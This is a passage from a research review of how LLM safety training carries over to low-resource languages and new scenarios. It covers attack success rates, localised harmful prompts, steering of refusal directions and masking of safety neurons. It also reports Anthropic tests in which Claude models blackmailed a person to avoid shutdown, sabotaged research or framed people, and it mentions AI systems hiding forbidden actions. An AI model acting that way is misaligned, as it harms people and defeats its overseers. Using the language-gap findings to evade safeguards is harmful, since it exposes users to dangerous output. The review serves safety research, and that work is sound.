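Like trained models, filters also need tests for false alarms on harmless prompts in each language.

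### How comparable are the results?

The next table gives average ASRs on MultiJail across only the languages left out of safety training. In each row, the new method's developers also ran the DPO and MPO baselines. The self-distillation rows use the on-policy version.

| New method | Model | Unseen languages | Before | DPO | MPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
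| Consistency loss | Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Self-distillation | Llama 3 8B | 6 | 28.9% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Self-distillation | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 27.0% | 26.0% | 17.5% | 15.2% |
| LASA | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 21.0% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| LASA | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 16.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 3.4% |

The new method has the lowest rate in every row, usually by a wide margin. Three teams using different techniques have now found that a model can become much safer in languages absent from its safety training, and that ordinary DPO achieves only part of the possible gain. This is fairly good evidence that the remaining failures in these languages are not inevitable.

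The table can't show which of the three new methods is best, because none of the papers tests its method against the other two and their starting rates differ too much to compare across rows. For example, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili ASR on MultiJail was 30.8% in Bu's tests, 56% in Yang's and 99% in Qin's, probably in large part because the teams treated nonsense responses differently.

Whether unintelligible answers count as failures can change how safe a method appears, even within one paper. When Bu's team applied MPO to Qwen2.5-7B, only 4.4% of its Swahili answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts counted as safe, but only 0.3% of its Swahili answers to MultiJail prompts counted as unsafe. The most likely explanation is that most of the answers were unintelligible and were counted as failures only in the PKU-SafeRLHF scoring.

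The comparisons with DPO and MPO also depend on how much effort each team put into the methods it hoped to beat. Qin's team searched the same range of settings for every method that involved training, and Yang's team tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each. Bu's team trained all methods on the same data, but warns that some of the older ones may have done worse than in their original papers because that data was of different quality. Even so, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Yang's team reports a Swahili ASR for DPO on Llama 3.1 of 19% in the main table but 29% in the appendix. LASA's 8% is lower than both, but the 10-point gap between them is almost as large as LASA's 11-point advantage over the better DPO figure.

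All the tested models are open, and most of the detailed results come from versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yang's team also tried LASA on versions of Qwen with up to 32 billion parameters. The average ASR was about 4%, similar to the result on the smaller versions. These methods need access to a model's weights or internal activity, so only the developers of closed commercial models could test whether the methods add anything to those models' existing safety training.

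The range of languages is narrower still, since every unseen language in the table is one of MultiJail's ten. Qin's and Yang's teams used the same ten languages for their additional tests on PKU-SafeRLHF and HarmBench prompts. Bu's team tested safety in a few others, such as Kurdish and Pashto, but had trained on all of them. Claims about low-resource languages therefore depend mostly on results in Swahili and Javanese, and researchers who repeatedly test on the same 315 prompts may select methods that happen to suit those prompts. Hausa and Zulu would be a harder test, because ordinary safety training had limited success in those languages with the Swiss model Apertus. It would be useful for a team that developed none of the methods to compare the consistency loss, self-distillation and LASA on the same models in these and other new languages, using one judge and a matching set of harmless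 prompts.

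## Do safety gains hold in unfamiliar scenarios?

Most of the results so far come from short, direct requests such as those in MultiJail. Real users also mention local politicians and institutions, switch between languages, and give models tasks that involve sending emails or running programs. Some studies of these scenarios measure how much training improved safety, while others test only finished models and so measure only how safe they are.

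### A Korean request or a Korean setting

Translating a prompt changes its language but not its setting. A question about an American weapons test site is still about an American site when asked in Korean. Lee and colleagues designed ROK-FORTRESS to separate language from setting. It has 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 don't depend on a country and are written in English and Korean. The other 670 have four versions each.

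| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | The original prompt | The names and institutions are Korean |
| **Korean** | A translation of the original | The language, names and institutions are all Korean |

Native Korean speakers wrote the Korean versions, replacing each American person, agency or place with a comparable Korean one.

Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. An answer's risk score is the weight of the "yes" verdicts as a percentage of the total weight, and a refusal scores zero. For example, if three questions have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that contains only the most severe item scores 50. The average scores of the 14 models ranged from 6 to 51.

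Using the Korean language and using a Korean setting both made models safer, although the team had expected a Korean setting to make them less safe. On the tasks that don't depend on a country, switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by an average of 10 points. Switching from a US to a Korean setting lowered it by an average of 4 points. The language effect appeared in 12 of the 14 models, and the setting effect appeared in all 14 when the prompts were in English.

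For most models, the effects of language and setting added up, but for two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, they overlapped. Switching to Korean lowered these models' scores by 7 to 8 points less when the setting was already Korean. A test that only translates American prompts would therefore exaggerate how much safer they are for Korean users.

The prompts may explain part of the language effect. Experts had refined the English versions against American models, and translation may have weakened the wording that made them effective. To check this, the team reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The models complied with an average of 9.6% of these requests, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five open models from outside Korea complied more often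 in Korean, by 6.0 points.

Neuwinger and colleagues also found that small open models were less safe in Korean than in English when given direct requests. On HarmBench prompts, Olmo-3-7B had an attack success rate of 1.3% in English and 38.6% in Korean, the highest of the 60 languages tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 9.9% and 30.7%. Whether a model is safer in Korean than in English therefore depends on the model and the kind of prompt.

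Some of the extra safety in Korean was over-refusal. Some models refused harmless counterparts of the prompts up to about twice as often in Korean. But when they did answer, 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean.

Errors by the judges could have affected the comparison too. The three-model panel that was most accurate on the original English prompts was much less accurate on fully Korean ones, so the team chose another panel that did reasonably well on every version. When people labelled a sample of 97 tasks, all five models checked still looked safer in Korean, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

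On two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, cultural adaptation made harmful prompts more successful. Lee and colleagues point out that KSAFE-MM includes images and new questions about sensitive Korean history and society, whereas ROK-FORTRESS changes the details of existing requests. This difference may matter a lot, because a request that names a Korean agency instead of an American one is still of a familiar type, but safety training may never have covered a harm specific to Korea.

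ROK-FORTRESS measures only the level of safety, so it can't show whether the closed models' caution in Korean is due to transfer.

### Local names in 60 languages

Rewriting prompts by hand, as the ROK-FORTRESS team did, is too slow for dozens of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues automated the work to build their dataset, MSafeTemp:

1. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance". The result is a template.
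2. The model translates the template.
3. It fills the slots in three ways: with general harmful terms, with local names, and with harmless terms. The local names come from a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events and institutions that matter to speakers of the language.
4. A second model checks whether each finished prompt is fluent and coherent and has the intended meaning.

The team applied this process to 200 HarmBench prompts in 60 languages, producing about 216,000 test prompts, of which 9,463 are localised. A translated prompt and its localised version come from the same template, so comparing them isolates the effect of localisation better than comparing unrelated prompts would. The table shows average ASRs for six open models across the 58 languages that have both versions.

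| Model | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.9% | 27.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Localisation made most of the models safer, as a Korean setting did in ROK-FORTRESS, but there were large exceptions. Olmo-3-7B's ASR was 1.3% in English, but in Slovak it was 35.0% on translated prompts and 55.3% on localised ones. A developer who had tested the model only in English would not have known about either Slovak result.

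The model that inserted local names into the localised prompts could also reword the sentences around them, so these prompts may differ from the translated ones in both names and wording. In a follow-up with 12 languages, the team kept the wording fixed. Apertus-8B's ASR was 11.2% with general terms and 13.1% with local names, and Olmo-3.1-32B's was 14.0% and 13.3%. Local names alone therefore made little difference to how often these models failed.

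Using local names instead of general terms changed which requests the models failed on. Of the requests that drew an unsafe answer with either wording, fewer than half did so with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localisation finds failures that translation alone can't. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, since swapping one general term for another can also turn a refusal into an unsafe answer. In a related test, scoring only one set of words per template missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer. Comparing the failures from two sets of general terms would test the conclusion. If those failures overlap just as little, the new failures found with local names come from trying more words and not from local knowledge.

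### Training on the templates

Neuwinger and colleagues also measured gains from training. They built the training data by applying the same process to 2,000 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, another public collection, in 44 languages, then adding harmless prompts and general instructions. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO, and tested them on 500 other WildGuardMix prompts and on HarmBench, which was not a source of training data.

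| Model | WildGuardMix, before | WildGuardMix, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.5% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 0.8% | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1% | 0.8% | 21.5% | 2.9% |

The relative gain was 92% to 95% on prompts from the familiar source and 86% to 87% on prompts from the new one, so most of the improvement carried over. When the team re-scored a sample of Apertus and Llama answers with two judge models from another developer, the new scores also showed large falls.

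The gain didn't depend on the models' earlier safety training. A version of Apertus-8B with no training beyond pretraining went through the same process and ended with a HarmBench ASR of 1.5%, almost the same as the released chat version's.

The hardest combination in these tests was a localised HarmBench prompt in a language left out of training, such as a Welsh prompt that names Welsh institutions. Across 15 such languages, Apertus-8B's ASR fell from 13.7% to 0.1% and Llama's fell from 10.5% to 1.3%. None of the prompts, languages or local names appeared in this training. But it did include about 39,000 localised prompts in other languages, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on translations would do.

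The same limit applies to harmful requests with misleading framing. Training reduced the attack success rate of these requests against Llama from 24.6% to 0.5%, but the training data contained about 56,000 requests with such framing.

The average improvement again has exceptions. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, although Amharic was one of the training languages. The original model may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful answers, and training may have improved its Amharic, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

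Llama's safety gains carried over better than its low rate of over-refusal. On average across languages, its refusals of harmless prompts barely changed in the languages it trained on (4.6% before training and 4.8% after), but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the 16 others. In Welsh they rose from 2.9% to 13.3%. The increase was larger on OR-Bench, another team's collection of prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless, where Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts really are harmful, so some of these refusals were correct. Even so, testing Llama only on harmless prompts built from MSafeTemp's templates would have missed most of the increase.

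The training also reduced the models' general ability. Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus-8B's fell from 63.3% to 51.4%.

### Mixed languages and longer conversations

Many bilingual people use two languages in the same sentence. *Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time, including GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers more often when prompts and answers mixed several languages than when they used only one.

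That study measured the level of safety, but its numbers are a poor guide to present-day use because the models are old and the mixtures were artificial. Song and colleagues also translated the answers into English and scored them with a tool for detecting toxic comments. That tool may miss dangerous instructions in polite language, and it may flag insults that don't help anyone do harm.

The main training experiments on RefusEU, MultiJail and MSafeTemp tested one language at a time. A model that learned to refuse in both Hindi and English might well refuse a mixture of the two, but those experiments can't confirm it. A simple test would be to train one copy of a model on separate Hindi and English prompts, train another on the same number of harmless prompts, and compare them on mixed-language sentences written by bilingual speakers.

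In longer conversations, the model's answer depends on everything said earlier, including its own replies, and a request can be harmful only because of what came before it. MSafeTemp's prompts are all single messages, so the gains of 86% or more that Neuwinger and colleagues report cover only a user's first message. They name longer conversations as a next step. A multilingual test of later messages would also need careful translation, since changing a detail in the first message can alter the meaning of the last.

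### From chat to tasks with tools

A model that can use tools, which developers call an agent, can do harm through its actions as well as its words. Anthropic tests its Claude models as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model manages a company's email and could blackmail the person about to shut it down, who is having an affair. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in these tests.

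In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, here involving tool use rather than low-resource languages.

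One experiment tested a remedy by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary chat training. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but it still improved noticeably faster on the fictional dilemmas. The effect was small. The experiment changed the tool descriptions and background instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

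### Advice that changed behaviour elsewhere

Kutasov and colleagues then compared training data that resembled the test with data that didn't. The first kind put the model in dilemmas much like the test scenarios, and the model behaved well in every example. In the second kind, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the model explained which options were acceptable and why. The model had no tools and no stake in the outcome of these conversations.

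The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Training size is in tokens.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, ordinary good answers | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
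| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on advice worked as well on the test as training it on dilemmas that resemble the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on advice also did better on an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour, and it had the best overall result. Training on the test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit.

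A low score on the dilemmas could therefore mean that the model had become safer in general or had only learned to handle those dilemmas. Among Anthropic's released models, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

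The two datasets differ in how their answers were written as well as in the type of situation. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour after training was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The answers for the test-like dilemmas went through a simpler process. The advice data may therefore have worked better mainly because its answers were better, and a fair comparison would rewrite both sets in the same way.

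Training on material even less like the tests also helped. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The stories weren't written to resemble the tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased it.

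These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly in fictional scenarios. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

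The two positions are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found training data whose effects carried over to new situations after trying many datasets, most of which worked less well, and their first attempt lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They also caution that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Lindsey offers a general judgement and doesn't say how often such training fails.

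Neither source settles whether this kind of training carries over to other languages. The main experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* don't compare languages, and Lindsey's remark is about contexts in general. A model that learned from English advice might behave just as well when the emails in the dilemma are in Thai, but that needs a separate test.

### Where new languages and new scenarios meet

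The table sorts the studies in this section by what they measured. A dash means that none of them measured the combination.

| Change in scenario | Level of safety only | Gain in seen languages | Gain in unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source of prompts | – | Neuwinger and colleagues | Neuwinger and colleagues, 16 languages |
| Local names and institutions | Lee and colleagues | Neuwinger and colleagues, with localised training data | Neuwinger and colleagues, 15 languages, with localised training data |
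| Several languages in one prompt | Song and colleagues | – | – |
| Longer conversation | – | – | – |
| Dilemma with tools | – | Kutasov and colleagues, with no comparison of languages | – |

The evidence on safety gains in a new language and a new scenario together is therefore strongest where the scenario changes least. The MSafeTemp prompts in unseen languages come from a new source, but they are still single requests for harmful help. For the largest change of scenario, from giving advice to acting with tools, there are no results in an unseen language.

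Even the MSafeTemp experiment has no results for familiar prompts in unseen languages, because its WildGuardMix test covers only the 44 training languages. Translating the 500 held-out prompts into the other 16 languages would show whether the losses from a new language and a new prompt source simply add up. Running Anthropic's dilemmas in several languages, before and after the advice training, would test this for a much larger change of scenario.

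## Why does safety transfer or fail to transfer inside a model?

A model's answers before and after training show whether a safety gain carried over to Swahili, but not why. If a model complies with a harmful Swahili request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have started to study the numbers a model calculates before it answers.

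### Concepts as directions

Researchers call the numbers in a model's internal vectors hidden activations. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 3,584 of them per token at each of its 28 layers. A weighted combination of activations can represent an idea such as harm, though a single activation usually doesn't.

A direction is a set of such weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how far the vector extends in that direction. For example, if the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, a prompt with activations of 5 and 10 scores 11, and one with activations of 5 and 0 scores 3. If harmful prompts reliably score higher than harmless ones, the direction carries information about harm. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

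The refusal direction at a given layer is

average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that activity along a single direction inside chat models strongly influences whether they refuse. Strengthening this activity made the models refuse even harmless instructions.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the XSafety team) measured the refusal direction with the same prompts in 14 languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and the German, Chinese and Thai ones influenced refusals in other languages much as the English one did. When the team strengthened the English direction in Gemma 2, the model stopped complying with harmful prompts in most languages.

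The exception was Yoruba, in which Gemma 2 still complied with 28% of harmful prompts, down from 58%. Without any intervention, the three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. The "safety-aligned languages" in the title are those in which models already refuse reliably, so the finding doesn't cover the languages where transfer is most in doubt.

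Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of vectors form tight, distinct clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so poor separation, at least by this measure, can't fully explain the failures.

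Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested refusal directions in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and strengthening the English direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 1%. At the same layer, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but strengthening the English direction still cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one about 5 to 10 layers later, and the Tajik direction was closest 5 to 10 layers earlier. Measuring at a single layer can therefore miss a signal elsewhere in the model.

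### Harm detected but not acted on

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models often detect harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, but only 44% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

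The team then measured a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored prompts in every language along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This held even in some languages where the models rarely refused.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, while in Amharic they score about 5 and 1. The scores still separate the two kinds of Amharic prompt, but the model refuses neither. Lowering the threshold to 3 for Amharic would fix this, and finding the right threshold takes only a few examples.

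Aziz and colleagues tested this idea with classifiers that take the activations as input. They calibrated each classifier with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on new prompts in that language and in the other five. The accuracy measure is F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (1 is perfect).

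In a second experiment, the system strengthened the model's harm direction when the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful and weakened it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. The last three columns show the harmful prompts that the models still didn't refuse.

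| Model | F1, same language | F1, other low-resource languages | Harmful prompts still not refused | Of these, missed by the classifier | Of these, flagged but still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 9% | 94% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.628 | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Calibrating on one low-resource language worked about as well for the others in Gemma, but not in Llama. Llama's F1 was 0.628, lower than the score of about 0.70 that a classifier would get by calling every prompt harmful, given that the test had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language.

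The paper's title fits Qwen best. In two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the model complied even though the classifier had detected the harm and the system had strengthened the direction, so moving a threshold would not fix them. Gemma had few remaining failures, and nearly all were detection errors.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a similar separation between detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the model, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came in later layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. The components most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but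 hardly at all in the last layer.

Strengthening the harm direction throughout the answer made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously complied with, and 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same strength made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. This is good evidence that the harm signal can cause refusals in these languages but is normally too weak to do so. This finding may not apply to other models, because Sarvam-30B reasons before answering, mostly in English, even when the prompt is in Tamil.

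### Prompts that never reach the English representation

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about four African languages in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). They built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili based on the English collection Do-Not-Answer. Each prompt has a literal version, which native speakers corrected after machine translation, and a localised version, which they rewrote to suit the local culture and way of speaking.

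The team measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in each language:

retained share = (English direction · other language's direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction).

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. If the English direction is (4, 0) and the Twi direction is (1, 3), the retained share is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. A negative share means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones along the English direction. The table shows the shares at layer 16, first for literal prompts and then for localised ones.

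| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Eleven of the twelve model-language pairs retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, and native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused relatively well in Swahili.

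Localisation made little difference. Within each language, the directions for literal and localised prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, partly because both were computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. The retained shares were already so low for literal prompts that unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main cause of the low shares.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They measured activations without changing them, so they can't show that a low retained share causes unsafe answers. They also warn that the way models split text into tokens could distort the measurements, particularly in Amharic, where words break into many fragments. The native speakers found repeated text, copied prompts and corrupted script in many answers, as well as some fluent Swahili answers that complied with harmful requests.

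### Do the two accounts conflict?

The evidence in the two papers conflicts less than their titles suggest. Oppong's and Aziz's teams both suggest that models encode harmful concepts without passing them on to the mechanisms that produce refusals. The teams differ on whether the signal appears along the direction used in English and other high-resource languages.

Their measures can also give different impressions of the same model. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points higher than harmless ones on average in English, but only 0.8 points higher in Twi. The retained share is 8%, which suggests an almost complete failure to transfer. But if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts in Twi each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a harmful prompt will outscore a harmless one 92% of the time. A classifier could detect harm in Twi quite well, even though the signal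 is far too weak to trigger a refusal.

That reconciliation doesn't work for negative shares. If harmful prompts score lower on average, the direction should usually rank them below harmless ones. The two studies overlap on Amharic and Swahili in versions of Llama and Qwen2.5, and three of those four language-model pairs had negative shares for literal prompts. Yet Aziz's team found that harm was detectable in all four. The difference could come from the prompts, from measuring a direction in ten languages instead of one, or from the choice of layer, which for Llama was 10 in Aziz's study and 16 in Oppong's. The results for Bashkir and Tajik show that the layer can matter a lot. Calculating both measures on the same prompts at every layer would show whether any conflict remains.

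### Detecting harm or detecting a topic?

The choice of harmless prompts is a more serious problem for Aziz's conclusion. The study compared requests for help with crimes to everyday instructions, which also differ in topic and wording. A direction that separates the two sets may therefore track mentions of weapons, for instance, without distinguishing a question about building a weapon from one about a weapon in a museum.

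Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes (simple classifiers of a model's activations) on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. They did this once with everyday harmless prompts and once with XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. The table shows the probes' AUC on Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

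| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe was nearly perfect in every language on the easy test, but on the hard test it did little better than guessing in Amharic. Results were similar for a second model, Aya Expanse. Poor translation is unlikely to explain all of this, since the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about the same on an automatic quality measure. Splitting words into many tokens may contribute, but Qwen2.5 splits Hindi words into about as many tokens as Amharic ones, and the probe did much better in Hindi. The two tests also used different harmful prompts, so the similar wording may not account for the whole drop.

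An English-trained probe may fail in another language even if the model has information about harm there, because that information could lie along a different direction. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with the same structure. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 even in Swahili, Turkish and Hindi, but approached chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The less text a language had, the more the directions associated with harm diverged from the English ones, and in the group with the least text they were almost perpendicular.

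These results suggest that both kinds of failure occur, in different languages. In Swahili, models seem to have usable information about harm, but it only partly lines up with the English direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the information itself is weak. This evidence is correlational, because a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses when it answers.

Some failures occur simply because the model didn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked whether models could identify what a harmful request was asking for. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99% of the goals in English but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. The models gave fewer harmful answers in those languages because more of their answers were useless, not because they refused more often.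 Studies that look for a harm signal should therefore also test comprehension, since a model may fail to detect harm because it didn't understand the request.

### Pathways shared between languages

Directions describe the combined activity of thousands of neurons, but other researchers have looked for the individual neurons that refusals depend on. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), masking the neurons associated with safety, which prevents them from responding normally, raised Qwen3-8B's average ASR by about 26 points. Masking the same number of random neurons had little effect.

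*Who Bridges Safety?* extends this to pathways, which are connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. A connection counts as a pathway if the two neurons tend to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first clearly changes the second. Shuyi Miao and colleagues identified pathways in English and nine other languages, then masked those that each language shares with English. The table gives the average ASR.

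| Model and test | No masking | Random pathways masked | Shared pathways masked | All the language's safety pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31% | 31% | 53% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 44% | 41% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 33% | 32% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 44% | 44% | 79% | 77% |

This intervention had a random control, so it shows that refusals in other languages depend on components that English refusals also use. Languages with more shared pathways were also safer before the intervention, but that is only a correlation. Languages with more training text might have more shared pathways and also be safer for other reasons.

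Masking only the shared pathways made Qwen3-8B less safe than masking all the pathways, even though the full set includes the shared ones. Masking the full set may have damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers, or some of the unshared pathways may not support refusal.

Miao's team also trained models by updating only the safety pathways, less than 1% of the parameters. To test transfer, they trained Gemma 2 with one language left out at a time. Across five left-out languages, the average ASR on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The smallest drop in percentage points was in Afrikaans (4.4% to 2.9%), which started with the lowest rate, and the largest was in Nepali (13.7% to 2.9%). The gains reached unseen languages, but the team didn't repeat this test with ordinary fine-tuning or random pathways, so it doesn't show that the chosen pathways were responsible. When no language was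 left out, training random pathways barely changed Qwen3-8B's ASR on MultiJail (28.1% to 26.9%, against 8.3% with the safety pathways), but it more than halved that model's ASR on AdvBench-x. In Llama, training random pathways achieved most of the improvement on both tests.

### What each account predicts for an unseen language

If a model detects harm in an unseen language but the signal is too weak to cause a refusal, safety training in English should help by making the model refuse at a weaker signal. The gain should be largest in languages where the signal from harmful prompts is already just short of causing a refusal. Over-refusal should rise in languages where harmless prompts produce almost as strong a signal as harmful ones. A few examples in the unseen language should correct much of the remaining error.

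If prompts in a language don't activate the English safety representation, training on more English refusals should do little for safety in that language. Improvement would require training that connects the languages, such as the consistency loss, or examples in the language itself or a close relative. The retained share before training should then predict the gain. Based on the work on pathways, the number of pathways shared with English should also predict it.

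If the model doesn't understand a language, safety training can make it refuse instead of answering with nonsense, but can't teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. Unsafe answers might even become more common later, as the model learns to write the language.

Earlier results give each prediction some support. Self-distillation without any Swahili made Llama 3 much safer in Swahili but did not fix most of Qwen3-8B's failures. This fits Oppong's results, in which only Llama retained much of the English signal in Swahili. It also fits the comprehension explanation, because most of Qwen's failures were nonsense.

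Qwen2.5-7B is a better test of whether a usable harm signal exists, because ordinary DPO in English did little to make it safer in Swahili. LASA's harm classifier, which learned from other languages, made it much safer in Swahili. The model's activations therefore probably contained a harm signal in Swahili that ordinary training had failed to connect to refusal, unless the classifier flagged nearly all Swahili prompts.

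None of these studies measured the harm signal in several languages and then used it to predict the gains from later training. A direct test would measure comprehension, the retained share and the separation of similar-looking prompts in perhaps 20 languages, then train the model on English refusals alone. It would then check which measurement best predicted the fall in attack success rate.

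## Do current models still have a safety gap between languages?

Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. One found almost no gap for most leading models, while another found that models often fail in low-resource languages on requests they handle safely in English. A small test of a single model found failures in every language tested except English.

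### MultiJail with newer models

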